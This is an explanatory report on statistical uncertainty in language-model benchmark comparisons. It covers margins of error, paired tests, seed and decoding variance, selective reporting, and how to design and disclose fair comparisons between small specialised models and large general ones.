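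The 1B model's 0.8-point lead over the 405B model would not be convincing even on the full MATH test set, where the margin of error would still be 1.8 points. The 3B model's 21-problem lead is better evidence, but it is also within its margin. The formula is only a rough guide for an exam as short as AIME, but a two-problem lead would be inconclusive however it was refined.

The same calculation applies to the retest on GSM1k's 1,205 new problems. If a model solves about 60% of both the old and new sets, its two scores could differ by 3.8 points by chance. The largest drop, 8 points, is well beyond that, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model means little.

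### What more runs can do

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, puts both kinds of luck into one formula. If a model answers each of n problems K times, then

variance of the score = (V + W/K)/n

where V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between problems and W measures how much its answers to the same problem vary. Only W shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. For an exam of 30 problems, that gives a margin of about 18 points with one answer per problem and 11 points with ten. With any number of answers it never gets below 10.

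Weibo ran VibeThinker-3B 64 times on each AIME 2026 problem, which removed most of the random variation between attempts from its score of 94.3, but the test still has only 30 problems. If the 1,920 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 1 point. If the model always solved some problems and always failed the rest, the margin would be about 8 points. The correct margin is between the two, and calculating it requires the results for each problem.

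Related questions also make the margin of error look too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

Greedy decoding should make a model give the same answer every time, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how freely a model picks less likely tokens) just to get steadier scores. At temperature zero, a model that used to solve a problem 51% of the time may always solve it, and one that used to solve it 49% of the time may never solve it. In a true-or-false example, lowering the temperature to zero triples V, from 1/12 to 1/4.

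A model's answers can also change between runs. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested ten prompting and search strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, and 12 models with a plain prompt, running each combination 30 times on six tasks. Scores varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7. On HotpotQA, the best strategy beat the second best in only 77% of paired runs. Shifts between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variation in scores, far less than the choice of task, question and system, but a small shift is enough to reorder two strategies with similar scores.

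### Comparing answers problem by problem

The margins in the table are usually too wide, because both models answered the same problems. A very hard problem lowers both scores and has no effect on the gap. A paired test therefore looks only at problems that one model solved and the other did not. If the first model alone solved b problems and the second alone solved c, then

gap = (b − c)/n and, for small gaps, SE ≈ √(b + c)/n

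As reported earlier, Llama 3.1 8B solved 92 GSM8K problems only with worked examples in the prompt and 91 only without them. The margin of error on the gap between the two prompts' scores is 2.6 points when calculated from the scores alone and 2.0 points when the results are paired by problem.

Comparing methods problem by problem might put some of the gaps in the table outside the margin of error. Codex's 2.4-point gain from Python under majority voting is about 32 problems, which would be outside the margin if the two methods disagreed on fewer than about 260 of the 1,319. That is quite possible, since the same model wrote both sets of answers. Gao and colleagues had the results they needed to check this. They could not run the same test against PaLM or Minerva because they had only the published totals for those models, and anyone who relies on a quoted score has the same problem.

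Even problem-by-problem results could not show that the smallest gaps are statistically significant. The best case for the 1B model is that it solved every problem the 405B model solved and four more. If two equally good models disagreed on four problems, one of them would get all four right one time in eight. Researchers usually require a probability of one in 20 or less. The three-question lead on GPQA Diamond is also too small to meet that threshold.

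Miller estimates that a paired test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference four times out of five, even if the models' answers don't vary between runs. Miller seems to have miscalculated the variance of the differences, which should be 1/12 rather than 1/9 given the assumed correlation between the two models. Correcting it lowers the figure to about 730. MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and AIME have too few questions by either estimate.

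### Twenty runs of nine small models

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so changing it gives a new run with everything else unchanged. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 seeds for each. Pass@1 varied between seeds by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40. The paper also describes 5 to 15 points as the standard deviation, but that must be a mistake. If answers are independent, chance can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points on 30 problems, and most of the values in the paper's own results for AIME 2024 are between 2 and 9.

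Averages became much steadier at around ten runs, the minimum Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for exams this small. They also changed the test conditions one at a time.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15 points; higher settings gave better peak scores but less stable ones |
| Top-p, which limits sampling to the likeliest tokens | up to 8 points |
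| Computing cluster, five in all | up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and 6 for a 7B model on AIME 2024 |
| Test software, two packages | none for one model; 22.2 against 17.7 for another on AIME 2024 |
| Prompt format | lower scores without the model's chat layout, especially for instruction-tuned models |
| Limit on answer length | lower scores when the limit cut answers short |

Some of these effects are partly luck. Five averages of ten runs each would typically span about 4 points on AIME 2024 even if the hardware made no difference. The 4.5-point software gap comes from three seeds per package, and luck could account for all of it.

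Developers tested the models under very different conditions. They averaged scores over 1 to 64 runs, set temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and capped answers at 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. The reported scores of two small models can therefore differ by several points even if the models are equally capable.

### What remained of the published gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues then reran published models under the same set-up, tuning the decoding settings for each. Developers had built several of these models by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The results are averages over ten runs, with the standard deviation between single runs.

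| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting point | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but these almost disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly on both exams. Its developers had announced that the 1.5B model surpasses OpenAI's o1-preview, but Hochlehnert and colleagues did not rerun o1-preview, so their test confirms that training improved DeepScaleR but not that it beats o1-preview.

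They may be too harsh on STILL-3, which they count among the models with no significant gain. They judge the new methods partly by whether the gains fall within the range of the starting model's single runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. STILL-3 gains 6.0 points on AIME 2024, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points from random variation in the answers, so the gain is probably real on those 30 problems. On AIME 2025 the gain is 1.7 points.

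LIMR, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025, which fits the evidence that Qwen2.5 models had memorised some of the 2024 questions. Gains from fine-tuning on solutions written by larger models carried over better to the 2025 test. OpenThinker, a 7B model trained this way, rose from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025.

### Luck in the training run

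Rerunning a finished model doesn't capture the random variation from training. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the variation from both training and answering. In the method they study, a frozen copy of the model is given the worked solution to a problem, and the model learns to match the copy's token probabilities on the model's own attempts. They repeated the training with three seeds, then had one of the trained models answer the problems with three seeds. The scores below are averages over four contests of 30 problems each, with eight answers per problem.

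| Model and version | Three answering seeds | Three training seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 34.0, 35.1, 35.3 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on attempts of up to 256 tokens | 38.1, 37.0, 36.7 | 38.1, 39.2, 37.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on attempts of up to 1,024 tokens | 35.3, 36.8, 36.6 | 35.3, 35.9, 34.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, untrained | 63.5, 62.2, 63.1 | – |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, up to 256 tokens | 60.8, 62.0, 61.4 | 60.8, 61.5, 62.0 |
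| OLMo-3-7B-Think, up to 1,024 tokens | 58.8, 58.9, 60.3 | 58.8, 59.2, 59.7 |

With 120 problems and eight answers to each, the averages vary by at most about 2 points. Scores on single contests vary more. Before self-distillation, the Qwen model scored between 20.4% and 27.1% on the Harvard-MIT tournament, depending on the random seed used for answering.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues compare all three training seeds with the untrained model's score under the first answering seed, which was its lowest. By that comparison, training on 1,024 tokens adds 1.3 points to the Qwen model's score, but the gain falls to 0.5 points against the average of the three baseline runs. The 256-token version still gains 3.3 points against that average.

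Changing the decoding temperature could affect scores more than self-distillation did. At the default settings, self-distillation added about 1.4 points to each of three models, but at temperature 1.0 the trained models scored 0.4 to 3.9 points below their untrained versions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the higher temperature alone raised the untrained score by 4.2 points. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, lost more than 9 points after self-distillation at both temperatures.

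### Reporting the best of several

Luck inflates scores more when a team tries many versions and reports the best one. The highest of ten runs of the same model is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above its true score. The R1-Distill model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so its best of ten runs would average about 36%. That is close to the 37.0% average of DeepScaleR, the only model in that group with a clear improvement on both exams.

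The same inflation occurs when a team chooses among prompts, temperatures or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) by their scores on the test itself. The title of Liu and colleagues' paper is based on the better of the 1B model's two search results on MATH-500. The other result is 5.2 points below the 405B model's score.

Developers can also select which benchmarks to report. OpenThinker2 scored far above its predecessor on AIME 2024 (53.0% against 30.5%) and AMC 2023 (87.0% against 71.4%). Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it did worse than its predecessor on three benchmarks that its developers left out of their blog post, including MATH-500 (81.6% against 88.3%) and OlympiadBench (46.9% against 55.6%). The omission may not have been deliberate, but readers of the post would have seen only improvements.

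Without self-checking, VibeThinker-3B beat DeepSeek V3.2 on one of five mathematics benchmarks, and the headline claim came from that one. If the two models were equally good, each would have a 97% chance of leading on at least one of the five.

When a paper reports every comparison, readers can correct for the number of comparisons. The checklist in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) includes a correction whenever there are many tests, and the simplest one divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 13 tasks, so a gain would have to exceed about 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.96. Codex's 6.4-point gain from using Python on GSM8K is 3.6 standard errors, which is above that threshold. Readers can't make this correction for versions that a team tried but never reported.

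### How often papers give a margin

Miller proposed that papers print the number of questions and the standard error with each score, adjust for related questions, and report paired differences when they compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Miller's proposals were published in November 2024, so the figure doesn't measure whether they changed anything, and there seems to be no similar count for later work.

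Some papers do follow the advice. *MARO* (2026), a paper on answering questions about Korean policy reports, uses paired differences and clustered standard errors, and runs every configuration three times. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports the spread over five seeds separately from the error due to the limited number of questions. It also resamples the paired results 2,000 times to see how often the ranking of two compression methods changes.

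*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives no error bars, on the grounds that its decoding was nearly deterministic and each model answered 9,142 items. The number of items is a fairly good reason, since the margin on a score from that many independent items is at most about 1 percentage point. Nearly deterministic decoding is a weak reason, because runs at temperature 0 can differ considerably.

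*Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports standard deviations for a 1.5-billion-parameter model of 0.8 points on GSM8K, 1.4 on MATH-500 and 2.4 on an AMC set. It calls its gains robust because they exceed one standard deviation. This threshold is low, because two single runs of an unchanged model differ by more than one standard deviation almost half the time.

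## Designing a fair comparison and matching the claim to the design

A margin of error can rule out luck as the cause of a gap in scores, but the gap may still come from a prompt, a tool, extra training or the marking. How many of these an experiment has to control depends on what the researchers want to claim. The table lists four kinds of claim found in reports of small-model wins, each broader than the one above it.

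| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This system outscored that one, as run | both scores on the same questions, comparable marking, the set-up behind each score, and a margin on the gap |
| This method adds so many points to this model | the same model with and without the method, on the same questions, with nothing else changed |
| The small specialised model is the better choice for this task at equal cost | both systems at their best prompts and the same total cost, on new problems like the user's own |
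| Large size is unnecessary for this kind of reasoning | several sizes with the same training and methods, on hard new problems from more than one source, and a gap smaller than a limit fixed in advance |

Codex writing Python easily supports the claim that it outscored PaLM-540B as run, since its lead is about four times the margin.

A claim about what a method adds also depends on the starting point. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested Oat-Zero, a reinforcement learning recipe, it raised Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH-500. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same base scored 74.7%. The recipe did add 21.8 points to the base model, but a reader could easily take that to mean it produced a better model than Alibaba already offered.

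A company choosing a model only has to run both systems the way it would use them and count the full cost of each. It doesn't need to measure what each method adds.

The claim that size is unnecessary is the hardest to support, because it requires showing that there is no difference, and a tie on a short test can't show that. If two models both score 70% on 500 problems, the margin of error on the difference is 5.7 points, so the larger one could still be 5 points better. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,000 problems, or about 1,900 if the researchers compare the models problem by problem and exactly one model is right on a fifth of them.

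Such claims also tend to be broader than the tests behind them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of AI assistance for people, advises against writing that AI "causes improvement" in something without defining the treatment and the study period. The claim "small models reason as well as large ones" similarly leaves out the problems, the tools and the computing budget.

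### Building the experiment

Suppose a team has tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and wants to compare it with a 70-billion-parameter general model. The team has each model answer in words and in Python, and scores both a single answer and a majority vote over ten answers, which gives eight scores. Ten answers from the small model take about as much computation as one from the large model, which has ten times as many parameters. The team can therefore use the eight scores to compare the models both at equal numbers of answers and at equal computation.

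The team commissions 1,500 new problems after both models have finished training. It then has to keep the problems for tuning separate from those for the final test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, calls mixing them one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five problems for trying things out by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test.

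Those proportions seem to put too few problems in the test set for comparing two models. They would leave at most 450, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points on the gap between the models' scores. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more, so the team could keep 300 problems for tuning and 1,200 for the test, which would bring the margin below 4 points.

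Each model needs its own prompts, because a style that works well for one model can lower another's score. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tried two common prompt styles on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With one style, Mistral-7B beat the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX by 12.1 points (50.1% against 38.0%). With the other, it won by 45.8 points (72.4% against 26.6%), because GPT-NeoX failed to follow the format and did about as well as guessing. A team that developed its prompt only on Mistral could have reported the larger gap in good faith.

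To spend equal effort on both models, the team writes 20 candidate prompts for text and 20 for Python, using the same worked problems. It tries all 40 on both models with the tuning problems and keeps the best five for each model and method. It tunes the temperature the same way, with the same number of trials. Averaging the final scores over the five prompts is safer than using only the top one, which probably ranked first partly by luck.

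Each model then answers every test problem ten times per prompt, in each of three runs. The average over the ten answers gives Pass@1, so the same answers serve both budgets. The total comes to

2 models × 2 methods × 5 prompts × 3 runs × 10 answers × 1,200 problems = 720,000 answers

A team that can't afford this should cut the runs first and the problems last, since the number of problems limits the margin most.

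The same program marks all the answers. NAAIMES allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to see what each can do, but holds that the scoring criteria should always be the same. This is difficult with Python because an interpreter prints a bare number, while a written solution has its answer somewhere in a sentence or a LaTeX box. If the program misses some of the written answers, some of Python's apparent gain will come from the marking. People should therefore check a sample of replies from each of the eight combinations. They should do this even if a language model does the marking. According to Biderman and colleagues, the field's "Key Problem" is that the best automatic judges of whether two answers mean the same thing are the models under test.

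A short trial run before the full one can catch a badly served model. According to NAAIMES, companies that host the same model may compress it differently or allow different text lengths, and it advises comparing early results with published scores and investigating large discrepancies.

The team should also write down its main comparison before seeing any test scores. Four small-model combinations and four large-model combinations give 16 possible comparisons, and someone who chose among them afterwards could support almost any conclusion.

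### Does the method help the small model more?

The scores in this table are invented.

| | Text, one answer | Python, one answer | Gain from Python | Text, vote of ten | Python, vote of ten | Gain from Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small specialised model (7B) | 66 | 74 | +8 | 71 | 78 | +7 |
| Large general model (70B) | 70 | 85 | +15 | 76 | 88 | +12 |
| Small minus large | −4 | −11 | −7 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

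A developer could truthfully announce that the small model with Python beats the large model by 4 points (74 against 70). Many readers would conclude that Python makes up for the small model's size. The number that tests this is the interaction, the difference between the two models' gains from the method:

interaction = [S(small, Python) − S(small, text)] − [S(large, Python) − S(large, text)]

As before, S is accuracy, here with the number of answers held fixed. A positive interaction means that Python helps the small model more. For one answer the interaction is 8 − 15 = −7, so giving both models Python widens the large model's lead. With 1,200 problems, the margin of error is about 3.6 points on the headline gap and 4.9 on the interaction, even without comparing the answers problem by problem, so both results are too large to be luck.

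The interaction has the larger margin of error because it combines the errors of four scores. Pairing the scores by problem usually reduces this margin. For each problem, the team subtracts the large model's gain from the small model's gain, then calculates the mean and standard error of the 1,200 differences.

In the table, ten answers from the small model with Python cost about the same as one from the large model with Python, but the small model scores 78 and the large model 85. In text, the small model leads by 71 to 70 at equal cost, which is well within the margin.

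A few real comparisons have all four scores. Correcting the arithmetic in chains of thought added 2.3 points to Codex and 1.7 to PaLM, so the interaction (the difference between the two gains) was only 0.6 points. When OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were given tools on AIME 2025, the interaction was +6.7 at medium effort and −2.1 at low effort, so its sign can depend on the effort setting.

The result can also depend on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues tested whether chain of thought helps stronger models more by plotting each model's gain against its accuracy without chain of thought. On GSM8K, the gain fell by 0.32 points for each extra point of baseline accuracy when the researchers only asked for a direct answer, and rose by 0.34 points when they forced the models to give one. They took the gain and the baseline accuracy from different prompt templates, a precaution worth copying. If both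 came from the same run, a model with an unlucky baseline would appear both weak and greatly improved by chain of thought, so chance alone would produce a trend.

The choice of scale matters too. Gao and colleagues quote chain-of-thought scores on GSM8K for three Google models, both with greedy decoding and with a majority vote over 40 answers.

| Model | Greedy | Majority@40 | Gain in points | Relative gain | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
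|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20B) | 4.1 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 78% | 1.8 |
| LaMDA (137B) | 17.1 | 27.7 | 10.6 | 62% | 1.9 |
| PaLM (540B) | 56.9 | 74.4 | 17.5 | 31% | 2.2 |

Voting helps the largest model most in points, the smallest most in relative terms, and all three about equally in odds. All three scales are valid, but a team that picks one after seeing the scores can choose its conclusion. Points suit a reader who wants to know how many more problems a model will solve. Odds work better for comparing models whose starting scores are far apart, and they are the usual scale for a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical model that can also give each problem its own difficulty. NIST, the US standards agency, applied models of this kind to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

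### When nobody can rerun the large model

Nobody outside Google could have filled in this grid for PaLM-540B. Biderman and colleagues point out that the only scores for unreleased models are those the developer chose to publish. When Meta's researchers compared the first Llama models with PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla in 2023, they had to copy the scores for those two models from their technical reports.

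Comparisons that rely on copied scores are risky. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected 101,843 published results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Those cases may be atypical, since people are more likely to rerun a result they doubt, but they give little reason to trust a quoted score to within a few points.

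If the large model is withdrawn or was never public, the small model's developers can at least run their own model under the set-up published for the large one, as well as under their own. Gao and colleagues did this when they gave Codex PaLM's worked examples. Developers can also calculate how much their method would have to add to the large model's score to cancel the lead. For PaLM that is 15.1 points, which is less than Python added to text-davinci-002, so the lead might have disappeared if PaLM had also used Python. If the figure were 40 points, the missing run would matter much less.

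Another option is to run the whole grid on an open model of similar size. This shows whether the method helps large models in general, although the headline model might have behaved differently.

A closed model that is still on sale is easier to deal with, because anyone can pay to rerun it. The report should give the exact version and the date, because the company may change or retire the model. Some tests will still be impossible, because many services don't provide the token probabilities needed to run them.

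Cost is a weak reason to skip a run, because the team can test a random sample of the problems. Using 300 of the 1,200 test problems doubles the margin of error on the gap to about 7 points. Running the large model with Python on those 300 is still more useful than running it on all 1,200 in text alone, because only the Python run can show how the method affects the large model. Both models must answer the same 300 problems.

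The claim should then make clear which comparison is missing. For Codex, it could read: "Codex writing Python scored 72.0% on GSM8K. Google reported 56.9% for PaLM-540B with chain of thought. PaLM's score with the same Python prompt is unknown." The phrase "much larger models" should also be removed from the abstract, since the size of Codex is unknown.

### Does the large model need fine-tuning too?

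Specialised training can replace Python in the grid, as in the Llemma experiment. On GSM8K, mathematical training added 25.9 points to the 7-billion-parameter model and 21.9 to the 34-billion one, an interaction of +4.0. The small model's slightly larger gain came from four times as much extra training, and it still finished well behind the tuned large model. Without that model, the comparison would have shown only the tuned small model beating the untuned large one.

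Someone buying a model may reasonably regard equal tuning as irrelevant, because buyers compare systems as sold. If nobody offers a tuned version of the large model, its hypothetical score is of no use to them. Small models also have the advantage of being cheap to tune, and insisting on equal tuning would remove that advantage from the comparison. NAAIMES's advice to test under conditions close to real use supports this view. Buyers are also among the intended readers of this kind of work. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited procurement specialists to comment on draft guidelines in early 2026.

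Comparing a specialised small model with a general large one changes both size and training, so isolating the effect of size requires a large model with the same specialised training. But "the same training" is hard to define. A recipe developed on a 3-billion-parameter model may work poorly at 300 billion, and training on the same number of tokens takes a hundred times as much arithmetic on the larger model. Researchers therefore need to tune the large model's training recipe separately, just as they need to write a separate prompt for it.

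A claim that size doesn't matter needs a tuned large model as a control. A claim about which model is the better buy needs that control only if the buyer could get a tuned large model, either by paying the developer to tune it or by tuning open weights. Such a claim should also be dated, because the systems on sale keep changing.

Researchers who cannot tune the large model can use partial substitutes. Testing the small model before and after its specialised training shows how much of its score comes from specialisation. Tuning a mid-sized model from the same family can show whether size still helps after tuning, at least over that range. Size did still help among the T5 models trained on reasoning generated by PaLM.

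### What to disclose

Readers can match a claim to its design only if the report describes the design, but Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they collected lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a score, the outsiders reported 16.6% of those settings and the developers reported none.

Published guidance overlaps a good deal. A comparison of a small and a large model should disclose:

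- **The exact test.** Reuel and colleagues trace a score of 0.994 on "MATH" for GPT-5 to MATH-500, the 500-problem subset, as run by Artificial Analysis. Readers need the subset, the version and the number of problems.
- **Who ran each model.** Quoted scores need a label and a source, and rerun models need a version, a provider and a date.
- **The prompts, and the effort behind them.** Biderman and colleagues ask for the full prompts and for how much prompt tuning each model received, and on which test sets.
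- **How the answers were produced and combined.** This covers temperature, length limit, reasoning effort, tools, the number of answers and the rule for choosing among them.
- **The marking code and the raw replies.** Hochlehnert and colleagues released theirs, along with a packaged copy of their software so that others could repeat the runs.
- **The uncertainty.** A standard error for each score is the minimum, and results for each problem let others compare models properly.
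- **The sizes and the costs.** Total and active parameters both matter, as do any verifier and any larger model that wrote training data.

With that information, an overstated headline is easy to correct. One example from March 2026 is *Alibaba's small, open source Qwen3.5-9B beats OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B*. The smaller model's win on GPQA Diamond was far inside the margin of error. The larger model's 17.1-point lead on programming is outside the margin even if the test had only 131 problems. Its lead on the Harvard-MIT tournament is about two problems out of 30, which is also too small to support a headline. A more accurate headline would be "Alibaba's 9B model ties OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on science questions, trails it in programming", with a note below it that the figures are Alibaba's.
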